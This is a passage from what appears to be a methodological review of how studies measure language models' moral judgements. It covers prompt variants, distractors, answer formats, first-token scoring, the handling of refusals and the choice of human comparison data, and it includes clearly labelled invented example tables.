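The two studies also changed different parts of the prompt. The surface edits altered the story, whereas Oh and Demberg mostly altered the instructions, labels and layout around it. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva altered the instructions, their flip rates rose above 20% as well. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer some support for this explanation. They found that the prompt template usually had more influence than the question on logits, the raw scores that a model converts into the probabilities of possible next tokens. A shift in these scores does not always change the top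 answer, though.

Another possible explanation is faulty scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models factual, reading and mathematical questions in 12 templates. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2, an open Google model, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. Those figures came from comparing the probabilities of the listed answers, not from the model's written replies. When a second model judged whether the written replies were correct, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) excluded one formatting variant from its main measure of spread because the variant had interfered with the scoring software on one benchmark.

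Faulty scoring can make a model look unstable, but it does not explain all of the instability. When Hua and colleagues had people check a sample of replies, the answers were consistently right or consistently wrong across all 12 templates for only 73% of questions. Average accuracy was steady even though many individual answers changed. Scoring also cannot explain why Llama 2 kept answering "(B)" in Oh and Demberg's study, since the model did write "(B)". Differences in model strength and in which part of the prompt changed probably explain most of the gap between the two moral studies. Running both sets of variants on the same models and dilemmas would show how much each contributes.

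### Context that should not matter

Psychologists have reported that people behave more helpfully near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpfully near a noisy lawnmower. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in models in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* They selected 30 short texts and 30 images, equally divided between pleasant, neutral and unpleasant, and placed them before moral questions. They left out extreme events such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from their usual duties. A typical text described a picnic or a foul smell, and the word "Later" then introduced the dilemma.

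On ambiguous dilemmas from MoralChoice, a collection of short scenarios with two possible actions, the texts moved the probability of a choice by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. On scenarios with an obviously better action, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, Llama 3.2 3B was about 30 points less likely to choose that action with an unpleasant text than with no text. Compared with a neutral text, however, unpleasant texts lowered no model's probability by more than 9 points, so most of Llama's drop came from having any extra text in the prompt. Mood mattered more when models judged other people's behaviour. Gemma 3 4B was about 53 points more likely to call an action wrong with an unpleasant text than with a neutral one.

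Three of the four models that read the texts had only three or four billion parameters. The effects were consistently smaller for the fourth, GPT-4.1, so they may be even smaller in current models. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effects, and for some models it increased them.

Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that moral irrelevance is subjective. A distractor may also fail the test by leading the model to answer a different question. With reasoning turned on, one small model in their study wrote that an earlier bad experience with a roommate "might influence their decision". It seems to have been predicting what a person in a bad mood would do, rather than judging what the person should do. Stating explicitly in the prompt whether the model should predict or judge would remove that ambiguity.

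A person's gender should not affect whether they deserve a raise. Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, rewrote 550 sentences, such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard", in 27 versions each, varying the subject's pronoun, number and gender. Nine models classified every version as fair or unfair. They generally called third-person sentences fair more often than second-person ones. They also favoured non-binary subjects over women and women over men. For GPT-4o, the gap between non-binary and male subjects was about 10 points.

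Random instability would not produce the same ordering in most of the models, so this looks like a real bias. But some of the variants may not ask the same moral question. In sentences without "he" or "she", the researchers showed gender by inserting explicit markers such as "as a man". When the sentence is about what someone deserves, readers may take the marker as part of the reason: "I, as a man, deserve a raise" sounds like a claim that men deserve more. Changing "he" to "she" carries no such suggestion, so the pronoun versions are better evidence on men and women. The non-binary versions always used an explicit marker.

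### Context that should matter

A model that never changed its answer would pass every stability test but still judge badly, because it would ignore morally relevant facts. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, therefore added relevant context to 302 dilemmas from MoralChoice. In one dilemma, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill the leader of the gang holding them. One variant adds that killing him could prevent further crimes, another describes the hostages' terrified screams, and a third makes the hostages "your family". Each of 22 models answered every version 60 times, ten times for each combination of three question forms and two option orders.

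Nearly all the models moved towards breaking the moral rule, usually by 5 to 15 points. People moved the same way in a survey of 132 participants on 20 of the dilemmas, in which each participant saw only one version of each dilemma. Their choices moved by 8 points when the text spelled out the benefits, 11 when it described suffering and 12 when it involved someone close. Most models responded most strongly to the stated benefits, which had the smallest effect on people.

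The survey also shows why agreement on the original dilemmas is not enough. GPT-4o mini matched the human preference on 65% of the 20 originals, the best result of any model. OpenHermes, a small open model, matched only 35%, but its shifts correlated more strongly with the human shifts for two of the three kinds of context. These correlations are rough because the 132 people were divided among four versions, which left about 33 answers for each. The human shift on a single dilemma therefore has a standard error of around 12 points, as large as the average shift, so even a model that responded exactly as people do would show an imperfect correlation.

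Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not include variants with irrelevant text. A neutral anecdote changed the answers of some of the small models that Shaw and colleagues tested, so part of the response to stated benefits or suffering could come simply from adding words. That explanation is less plausible for the family variant, which replaced a few words and barely lengthened the scenario. Future studies could separate the two effects by adding a relevant sentence to one copy of each dilemma and an irrelevant sentence of the same length to another.

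Some additions are hard to classify as either changing the moral question or preserving it. In one of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's posts, a man questions his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, since caffeine makes her anxious. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question, three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him. The new sentence adds nothing about what he did, but it reveals his attitude, and someone who is sure of his innocence may seem less considerate than someone who asks. Researchers who include such a variant should not count a changed verdict as an error.

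### Who tells the story, and who decides

Rewriting a first-person account in the third person raises a similar difficulty. When someone describes their own quarrel, a sensible listener allows that they may have left out something unflattering. An anonymous third-person narrator has no obvious stake, so the same facts may seem more reliable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva caution that such rewrites can also subtly change how prominent someone's intentions seem or how socially distant the people are. A changed verdict might therefore be a reasonable response to the change of narrator.

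Researchers can state in both versions that the account is complete and accurate. If the verdict still changes, the teller's reliability is a less likely reason. They also need to check that changing a pronoun has not made the sentence ambiguous. In one of Fernandes and colleagues' sentences, about a man who deserved payment from his male patient, "he keeps him healthy and safe" could have meant that either man was caring for the other, so they gave the patient a name.

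Asking the model to imagine being one of the people involved is a larger change. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) gave GPT-4o the same dilemmas from three viewpoints. Its average moral score was 2.72 as an outside observer, 3.30 when it was told to imagine being the narrator, and 1.82 when it was told to imagine being the narrator's opponent. Llama 4 Maverick's scores moved in the same directions. People who took the instruction seriously would probably shift in roughly the same way, since parties to a dispute tend to see it from their own side.

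Making the model responsible for the act changes the question again. *ABHBench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) cast 12 models as androids in scenes from the video game *Detroit: Become Human*. Nine chose significantly differently in a full scene, with images and dialogue, than in a short written version of the same dilemma. The full scene adds so much material that the comparison does not isolate the effect of being the one who acts. Even if it did, a difference between a model's choice as the one who acts and its judgement as an outsider would not necessarily be an error, because many people think that a person may refuse to kill even when an outsider would judge the outcome of killing to be better. Studies should therefore report results for models as advisers separately from results for models as agents.

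### One description for a whole study

Researchers usually vary the dilemmas thousands of times but write the surrounding prompt only once, and the results can depend heavily on that prompt. In *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024) put 6,500 Moral Machine dilemmas to several models in ten languages, using the website's own generator and translations. GPT-3.5 tended to save the smaller group, whereas Takemoto had found that it tended to save the larger one. Llama 2 refused every prompt, although it had answered most of Takemoto's.

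Vida and colleagues attribute the refusals to the different descriptions of the dilemmas. For GPT-3.5, they suspect the instructions. Takemoto asked which case was better for autonomous driving, whereas they told the model in the system prompt that it was a self-driving car and had to choose a scenario. They call this speculation and did not test it. Unlike Takemoto, they also randomised the order of the outcomes, set the temperature to zero and presented 13 dilemmas in one conversation, so earlier answers could influence later ones. Takemoto's scenarios also had the imbalance that Oh and Demberg found, which can produce a false preference for larger groups.

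Llama 3 70B may also have misunderstood their wording. Its four marked preferences were for pets over humans, fewer people over more, lower status over higher, and passengers over pedestrians, all the reverse of what human visitors preferred. A model with ordinary preferences would produce this pattern if it took "choose one of the two scenarios" to mean choosing the group to save, when the researchers meant choosing what the car does. A few control items with an obvious answer, like Oh and Demberg's, would reveal such a misreading.

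Using more dilemmas does not solve this problem. It narrows the confidence interval around each AMCE, but that interval applies only to the one prompt the researchers used. Vida and colleagues used 6,500 dilemmas and Takemoto used tens of thousands, but each study shows how GPT-3.5 responds to only one way of asking.

### Choosing the variants

The simplest approach is for everyone to use the same fixed list of prompt variants. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* applied the same five variants throughout, including a paraphrase, a reordering of the instructions and a change of format. Fixed lists make studies easy to compare and repeat. But the results hold only for the listed prompts, which are chosen by judgement, and developers could train a model to handle those prompts well.

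Researchers can draw a broader conclusion from a random sample of prompts if they first define the population. They might combine four introductions, five forms of the question and six layouts into 120 prompts, then test 20 drawn at random. They can then estimate the results for all 120, with a margin of error. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) likewise argues for treating a model's performance on a question as a distribution over equivalent wordings. The sample cannot represent wordings outside the population, so the introductions and question forms should resemble those that real users or other researchers would write.

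Both approaches depend on the variants being equivalent, and current studies differ widely in how carefully they check this. Two reviewers read 100 of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's roughly 30,000 rewrites. They agreed that all 100 kept the central conflict, and 94 passed every check. But a rewrite can keep the central conflict and still change something morally relevant, as the deleted height and weight show. Fernandes and colleagues found mistakes in the sentences a model had converted for them, so they checked all 3,850 by hand.

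If reading every variant is impractical, a larger random sample would at least give a usable error rate. The readers should see the original and the variant side by side and say whether anyone could reasonably answer the two differently. They should do this before the models answer, so that nobody is tempted to reject a variant because it produced an awkward result.

There is no established number of variants. Hua and colleagues found that 12 templates gave nearly the same spread and model rankings as more than 100, but they used science questions with correct answers. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that the share of questions answered consistently fell with each added paraphrase, up to the maximum of five. These results are compatible because an average becomes more stable as wordings are added, while each added wording gives a model another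 chance to answer inconsistently.

Researchers who want an average over wordings can estimate from a small pilot how many wordings they need. Suppose a model's AMCE for age has a standard deviation of 0.10 across randomly drawn wordings. The standard error of the mean over k wordings is then 0.10/√k, which is 0.10 for one wording, 0.05 for four and 0.025 for 16. Four wordings would be enough to establish that an AMCE of 0.50 is positive, but even 16 could not reliably distinguish 0.06 from 0.02.

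## Forced choices, ratings, free text and refusals

Once researchers have worded a dilemma, they have to decide what counts as an answer. A model can pick from a list, give a number, or write free text for someone else to classify. With some models, researchers can also read the probability of each option instead of using the written answer.

| Method | What it assumes | What it loses | New error it brings |
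|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | The model leans towards a listed option | Neutrality, conditions, other courses of action | Position, label or wording decides close cases |
| Rating scale | The numbers mean the same to models and people | What the model would do if it had to choose | A habit of giving high, low or middling numbers |
| Free text, coded afterwards | The text takes a position that a coder can identify | Direct comparison with most existing human data | Misclassified replies |
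| First-token probabilities | The first token matches the answer the model would write | Refusals, qualifications and reasoning | A recorded choice where the model would write a different one, or none |

### The dispute over forced choice

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, argued that constrained questionnaires misrepresent what models say when they can answer freely. Their example was the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. Of the 12 earlier papers that had given the test to language models, 10 used prompts designed to make the model pick one of the four answers.

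Röttger and colleagues first left out the instruction to pick an option. Five of their ten models then chose an option on at most one proposition, and even the most compliant model failed to choose about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 of these failures, 63% of the replies argued for both sides, 22% argued for one side and only 6% declined to answer. Röttger and colleagues argue that a choice a model makes only under pressure is poor evidence of its values. Adding "or I will lose my job" to the instruction got more answers from one version of GPT-3.5 but made the Llama 2 models stop complying.

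They then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write about each proposition, for example in a blog post. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed when choosing from the list but mostly disagreed in writing. The written answers were only somewhat more stable. Across ten wordings of the request, Mistral's answers contradicted each other on 10 propositions in writing and 14 in multiple choice, and GPT-3.5's did so on 13 in writing and 23 in multiple choice.

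None of the reversals between formats went from disagreement to agreement. The models were therefore probably not just expressing different politics in each format, since that should have produced some changes in both directions. A tendency to choose "agree" in the list, or to disagree in essays, would explain the pattern better. Testing each proposition alongside its opposite would help distinguish such a tendency from a political view. The written task also constrained the models, because its prompt demanded a "clear stance".

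Defenders of forced choice argue that most of the human data came from forced choices. If a model may answer "it depends" but the human participants could not, any difference between them may come from the format. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test as a consistent basis for large-scale comparison, but concedes that it misses much of what a free answer would contain. *Do large language models rank moral values?* asked for a single number so that every reply would count as a choice between two moral principles.

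*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared 11 models with people. None of the models differed significantly from people when answering on a five-point scale, but nine did when giving open-ended answers. The human data came from four computer science students who rated 20 scenarios on the five-point scale. The models' open-ended answers were therefore compared with human ratings, and some of the gap may come from this difference in format. With only four raters, the lack of a significant difference on the scale is also weak evidence of agreement.

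The defenders' reply justifies using forced choice to compare models with existing forced-choice data, but not to draw conclusions about what models will tell users, who rarely give them a list of permitted answers. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the way people are likely to use them and limiting claims to the setting tested.

### Do the formats agree?

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared short and long answers to everyday dilemmas from five families of small open models. The values favoured in short answers correlated only weakly with those favoured in long answers. However, Nair and Wang measured the two differently. They counted a short answer as favouring the values behind the action the model chose, and a long answer as favouring the values whose arguments the model put first, as the prompt had told it to do.

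Noise may also have lowered the correlation, because long answers with different numbers of arguments often agreed poorly with one another. The expected correlation between two measures with reliabilities r₁ and r₂ is at most √(r₁r₂). If both reliabilities are 0.5, even two perfectly matched sets of values would correlate at about 0.5.

Free text and ratings agreed much more closely for the newer models in Huang's study. Moore and colleagues, cited in *GYROval*, also found that multiple-choice and open-ended answers were relatively consistent. The formats probably agree best when a capable model is asked the same question in each, as in Huang's study. Asking for an essay with ten arguments changes the task as well as the format.

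### Adding and removing options

Researchers can avoid the mismatch with human data by giving people the new format too. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, gave people and 15 models 307 dilemmas, first with two options and then with four. One added option was a compromise, and the other reframed the problem, for example by bringing in someone the dilemma had overlooked. People chose an added option about 61% of the time and the models about 60%. The two-option version had therefore often made respondents choose between two actions when they would have preferred another.

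Choi and colleagues report that models agreed with people more on the added options than on the original ones, but agreement was no stronger on the added options when measured against chance. The models chose an added option about 67% of the time when people did, and an original option 50% of the time when people did. Because the models chose added options 60% of the time overall, choices unrelated to the human ones would have produced agreement of 60% on the added options and 40% on the original ones.

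Adding options also introduces a new source of error, because who writes them can affect the results. The models chose the added options 41% of the time when people had written them and 82% when GPT-5 had, while humans chose them 60% and 62% of the time. The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, so authorship may not explain the whole gap, but a study that relies on one model to write the options risks favouring models with similar preferences.

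In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025), models could choose a selfish action, an altruistic one or a balance of the two. Every model chose the balance every time, so Andric removed that option. The forced choice showed differences between models that the pilot had not, with the 24 models in the main study choosing the altruistic action between 48% and 85% of the time.

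Andric says the restriction was necessary to prevent hedging, but recommending a compromise is not always hedging. In one scenario, the model must say whether a friend with $100 should keep it all or donate it all, when many thoughtful people would recommend donating part of it. The forced choices show what models recommend when compromise is impossible, which is useful as long as the report also includes the pilot result.

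### Ratings and the Greatest Good Benchmark

A rating can record a weak preference or none, but models may be biased towards particular numbers. Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) tried to correct for this bias in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, which uses the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a set of nine statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five statements concern impartial beneficence, or helping others equally even at personal sacrifice. Four concern instrumental harm, or hurting some people to benefit a larger number.

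The original instructions explain only the numbers 1, 4 and 7 on the seven-point scale. Marraffini and colleagues wrote six new versions that list all seven answers, some as numbers and some as words. In some versions the scale is inverted, so that 7 means "strongly disagree" or the verbal answers run in the opposite order. Fifteen models responded to each statement ten times in each version, reasoning before they answered, which gave 540 answers per model. The researchers converted the inverted answers back to the original scale and averaged all six versions.

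They justify this by arguing that a prompt can only push a one-dimensional rating up or down. The push cancels only if it is also equally strong in both directions. Suppose a model's view is s and it adds b to whatever number it would otherwise give. On the normal scale it answers s + b. On the inverted scale it answers (8 − s) + b, which converts back to s − b. The average is s. The invented cases below show when averaging works and when it fails.

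| Habit | Model's view | Normal answer | Inverted answer | Inverted answer, converted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Adds 1 but cannot exceed 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Moves one step towards the middle | 7 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Overlooks the inversion | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

In the last case, a model that clearly agrees ends up looking neutral. Marraffini and colleagues guarded against this by discarding 5 of their 30 measurements because the answers varied more than a cut-off they chose by looking at a histogram. For instance, Falcon 40B's impartial beneficence ratings averaged 4.27 with a standard deviation of 2.76, close to the maximum of 3 that would result if half the answers were 1 and half were 7. Because the variance was calculated across different statements, a model that firmly accepted some and firmly rejected others could also look inconsistent.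 Measuring the variance within each statement would avoid this.

Most of the models rejected instrumental harm more strongly than the human sample did. The human average was 3.31, and GPT-4's was 2.04. Most models also endorsed impartial beneficence more than people did, although Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro endorsed it less. The human averages came from the original scale, without inversion. If people tend to agree with statements, their averages still contain that tendency, while the procedure removes at least some of it from the models' averages. Correcting only the models' averages can create a difference between models and people as well as remove one.

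Subtracting how often models choose altruistically from how altruistic they rate themselves does not measure overconfidence, because agreeing fairly strongly with statements about being altruistic is not a prediction of how often one will choose altruistically. Andric's models rated their own altruism at 5.65 out of 7 on average, which is 77.5% of the way up the scale, and chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. The difference does not support Andric's conclusion that models overestimate their altruism by about 12 points.

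*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) avoids that problem by comparing the relative standing of ten values within each model. When ten models moved from a rating questionnaire to concrete conflicts, an average of 7.8 shifted in the same direction on each value, compared with about 6.2 if the directions were random. Some change in priorities is to be expected, because a model can rate every value as important but must choose between values in a conflict.

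### Coding free text

Free text is useful only if the coding is accurate. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) had language models answer public opinion questions and tested several ways of identifying the option chosen in each reply. Software that searched for set phrases was right 55% of the time. A small language model was right 35% of the time when given no examples, and 99% of the time after training on 1,000 replies that people had labelled.

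Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort replies into agreement, disagreement or neither. In samples of 100 replies per model, GPT-4's labels matched human labels on 99% of Mistral's replies and all of GPT-3.5's. However, only 5% of the 200 replies belonged in the "neither" category, so the test is little evidence of how well GPT-4 recognises neutral answers. Researchers who want to count refusals or hedges should have people label enough of them to report the classifier's accuracy on those replies separately.

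### Reading the first token

Researchers can compare the probabilities a model gives to "A" and "B" as its first token, instead of using its written answer. A single request gives both probabilities without repeated sampling. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that this method suited older models, which followed instructions so poorly that their written answers were often impossible to interpret.

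A chat model may begin its answer with "Sure" or "I cannot" instead of an option letter. Suppose it gives "I" a probability of 0.90, "B" 0.06 and "A" 0.04. First-token scoring compares only the option letters, so it records "B", even though the model would usually begin with "I" and may well go on to refuse.

Wang and colleagues compared first-token scoring with written answers on 414 opinion questions, each with its options in ten different orders. The two differed up to 66% of the time for Llama 2 7B, compared with 13% for Llama 2 70B. Refusals caused much, but not all, of the mismatch. When the prompt included "C" as a sample answer, first-token scoring recorded "C" for about 85% of Llama 2 70B's answers, while its written answers were spread more evenly. Llama 2 7B refused every question in the moral scenarios section of a general knowledge test, and first-token scoring would have recorded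 those refusals as moral judgements.

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of recording models' answers, using 32 million simulated survey responses. Ten open models predicted real people's political answers from short descriptions of those people. Methods that used token probabilities generally did worse than methods that restricted output to valid options. In the largest models, agreement between answers given under different option orders and labels was 0.27 for first-token scoring, 0.74 for restricted choice and 0.76 for coded free text, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

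These results may not apply to a model's own moral judgements, because the task was to predict other people's answers. Restricting the output also makes refusal impossible. The results do not rule out every use of probabilities. According to *GYROval*, Shen and colleagues gave ten models a survey of values and found that scoring the probability of a whole answer was the most robust method.

Models that reason before answering create another difficulty, because their first token begins the reasoning. Ahnert and colleagues therefore measured the first token after the reasoning, but by then the reasoning may have settled the answer. If a model's reasoning leads to "A" in six runs out of ten and to "B" in four, the probability of "A" might be 0.99 in the first six runs and 0.01 in the other four. A measurement from any one run would suggest near certainty, but the model's overall probability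 of choosing "A" is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60. To estimate this overall probability, researchers have to repeat the reasoning as well as the answer.

Many companies do not release the probabilities their models assign to answers. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, could not obtain them for Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash or the reasoning models it used. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) used only open models because its method required these probabilities. For most leading models, counting written answers over repeated runs is the practical choice.

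### Refusals as data

Discarding refusals, as the Moral Machine studies did, is harmless only if the model would have answered the refused dilemmas much as it answered the others. In the invented results below, every dilemma is a choice about whether to break a moral rule for a better outcome.

| Dilemmas | Break the rule | Keep the rule | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 about lying | 40 | 10 | 0 |
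| 50 about injuring someone | 3 | 27 | 20 |
| All 100 | 43 | 37 | 20 |

Without the refusals, the model breaks the rule in 43 of 80 answers, or 54%, and looks mildly in favour of doing so. But all 20 refusals were on injury dilemmas, where the model kept the rule in nine out of ten answers. If it had answered those 20 in the same proportions, it would have broken the rule in 45 of 100 answers and looked mildly opposed.

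That correction is also a guess, since the refused dilemmas may have been the most disturbing ones. It is safest to report the lowest and highest possible figures, which are 43% if the model would have kept the rule in all 20 refused dilemmas and 63% if it would have broken it in all of them. These results therefore do not show which side the model favours overall, but they clearly show that it treats lying and injury differently.

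Researchers should report the refusal rate for each kind of dilemma and keep refusals separate from ties, requests for more information and unreadable replies. Resending a prompt until the model chooses an action hides refusals, as does discarding them, so studies that resend prompts should report the number of attempts. Scoring a refusal as half a vote for each side also misrepresents it, because rejecting both actions is different from judging them equally good.

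### The kidney-allocation study

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured indecision directly in *Who Gets the Kidney?*. They asked nine models from 2024 and 2025 which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents, and the 14 pairs came from an earlier study with people. Each model went through the pairs 60 times in the order the people had seen, with its previous answers still in the conversation.

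When the researchers added the option to flip a coin, people used it fairly evenly across the pairs, while the models rarely used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models but much less than people. The researchers then replaced the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". The models still rarely expressed indecision, although the wording affected how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so.

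They also checked the original two-option choices by starting a new conversation for each pair, shuffling the pairs, and describing Patient B before Patient A. For four of the models, the table shows the share of pairs on which the preferred patient changed.

| Model | New conversations | Pairs shuffled | Patients swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 36% | 14% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29% | 43% | 0% |
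| GPT-4o | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Nearly all the changes came from pairs in which the patients had different numbers of dependents. Shuffling and swapping hardly affected how often the models used the coin, and three models used it slightly more in new conversations. The low rate of indecision was therefore more stable under these checks than some of the choices were. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preferred patient in 5 of the 14 pairs when the descriptions swapped places. In those pairs, its choice in effect depended on the order of the descriptions, which is as arbitrary as a coin flip. The swap left each patient's letter unchanged, so it did not test for label bias.

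In a check on temperature, GPT-4o always preferred the lighter drinker in one pair at a temperature of 1, but always preferred the heavier drinker at 0 and 2. DeepSeek-R1 did the same. Temperature is an unlikely cause, since a middle setting should not produce the opposite of both extremes. Something else may have differed between the runs, perhaps how that pair was presented or coded.

Dickerson and colleagues conclude that models tend towards firm judgements even when they may abstain. This tendency depends partly on the form of abstention offered. GPT-4o rarely chose to flip a coin to decide which patient received a kidney, yet it always chose the neutral midpoint when Khan and colleagues offered one. All of Andric's pilot models chose a compromise whenever they could. Choosing a midpoint rates two options as equal, a compromise gives something to each side, and a coin toss leaves one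 patient without a kidney. Hosseini suggests in Fetzer's article that people may choose indecision to avoid responsibility for the outcome. If so, a model that seldom flips the coin is not necessarily more confident than people are.

The overall rate of indecision also doesn't show where the indecision occurs. After Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on the decisions of 132 people, the models flipped a coin instead of choosing a patient much more often. But more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they didn't flip in more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had.

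## The human standard of comparison

An agreement score depends on the human answers as much as on the model's. Researchers choose whose answers to use, what question to ask those people and how to combine their answers. Each choice can make the same model look closer to people or further from them.

### Which humans

The Moral Machine's decisions came from volunteers who found the website, so its averages describe only people who visit such a site. Cheung and colleagues used a far smaller but representative US sample, which gives less precise figures for a much better defined population. Users of the forum Am I the Asshole judge real conflicts, but *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) cautions that they are people comfortable discussing personal matters online and that their judgements probably reflect Anglo-American norms. National surveys reach dozens of countries,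 though they usually ask about general practices such as divorce or bribery rather than particular dilemmas. Moral philosophers disagree with one another too, even though they may seem the best standard for a model that gives advice.

The choice of human comparison group can matter even within one country. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet with 1,675 Iranians from four earlier studies, who had read moral dilemmas in Persian, English or Arabic. Both models answered "no" to the four questions below. The table gives the share of people in each language group who said "no".

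| Question | Persian | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a man off a footbridge to save five others? | 63% | 65% | 50% |
| Keep the money from a lost wallet? | 86% | 83% | 86% |
| Lie on a résumé? | 77% | 80% | 76% |
| Meet a judge socially to help win a case? | 65% | 52% | 74% |

On the question about the judge, the models agreed with three-quarters of the people who read it in Arabic but only half of those who read it in English. On the footbridge question, the models agreed least with the Arabic group. These differences are too large to attribute to chance, but they barely show in the average over the four questions, which is 73% for Persian, 70% for English and 72% for Arabic. A report that the models "agree with Iranians about 70% of the time" would be accurate but would leave out how much agreement on individual questions differed between languages.

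### What a correlation of 0.90 can hide

*EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) compared 20 models with the World Values Survey, in which people in 55 countries rated how justifiable they found 19 practices. The study converted the ratings to a scale from −1 (never justifiable) to +1 (always justifiable) and averaged them for each practice in each country. Each model had to score all 1,045 combinations of country and practice. Claude 3 Opus did best, with a correlation of 0.90 between its scores and the survey averages.

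Mohammadi and colleagues call this moral alignment, but they prompted the model to work out whether the behaviour was acceptable "in that culture". The result is therefore evidence of what Claude 3 Opus knew about other people's norms. It provides little evidence of the model's own judgements, which could not match the averages of 55 countries at once.

Even as a test of knowledge, the correlation is less demanding than it looks. People in most countries judge theft more harshly than divorce, so a model can score well by ranking the practices correctly while knowing almost nothing about the countries. In this invented example, the model has the two countries the wrong way round on every practice:

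| Practice | Survey, country A | Survey, country B | Model, country A | Model, country B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Gambling | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Divorce | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The correlation over all six pairs is 0.92. A researcher testing a model's knowledge of countries should compute the correlation across countries separately for each practice.

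Pooling also hides regional differences. Averaged over all 20 models, the correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest, compared with about 0.77 overall. (The 0.90 figure is for the best model alone.) The ranking of models also depended on the survey. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small Chinese model, came 18th of 20 on the World Values Survey but fourth on a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, which covered eight practices in 39 countries.

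Country averages lose information. An average of 0 can mean that most people answered near the middle of the scale, or that half said "always" and half said "never". Mohammadi and colleagues also entered refusals and "don't know" answers as 0, which they acknowledge pulls the averages towards 0. If 10% of a country's respondents gave no answer and the rest averaged −0.90, the recorded average would be −0.81.

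This coding may partly explain why the models' scores for wife beating, which averaged −0.87, missed the survey averages by 0.37 to 0.55, depending on the group of models. A score so close to −1 leaves little room for survey averages below it, so most of the error must come from countries whose survey averages were less negative than the models' scores. Some of those countries may be more tolerant of wife beating, while others may have had more people who declined to answer.

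### Should people and models get identical materials?

Barabadi and colleagues gave the models the original wording, options and rating scales from the human studies. They knew that models can favour an option because of its position or label, but kept the original format in their main analysis to compare the models directly with people. Defenders of forced choice also point out that a change made only for the model could itself cause a difference in the answers.

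Barabadi and colleagues still did not give the models and the people quite identical materials. When a model replied that it had no moral preferences, they sent a follow-up message asking it to choose. They also compared a single answer from each model with the answers of people who had read the questions in one of three languages, so most of those people had read a different text from the model.

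The paper reports a separate check for format bias that involved reordering the options. However, the table it cites for this check compares versions of the models instead. ChatGPT 4 and 5 made the same choice 82.4% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 did so 70.6% of the time. These figures suggest that a result for one version may not hold for the next, but they don't show whether option order affected the answers.

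The argument against relying on identical wording is that the same words can measure different things in different respondents. When Cheung and colleagues reversed their questions, most models leaned towards "no" on both versions, while people did not. A model with that bias could appear less willing to act than people even if it shared their view of the action.

The question format also affects people, though in different ways from models. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues ran six studies with 719 participants and found that people could reverse their ranking of two actions when the method of asking changed. The human answers in an old data set therefore already reflect the format used to collect them, and giving the model the same format does not remove that effect.

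A better solution is to vary the format for both. In the simplest design, half the prompts ask whether someone should act and half ask whether they should refrain, and each question appears with the answers in both orders. People and models receive all four versions, with results such as these invented ones:

| Question | Answers listed as | People who support acting | Model runs that support acting |
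|---|---|---|---|
| Should the doctor act? | Yes or no | 62% | 45% |
| Should the doctor act? | No or yes | 58% | 35% |
| Should the doctor refrain? | Yes or no | 58% | 75% |
| Should the doctor refrain? | No or yes | 62% | 85% |
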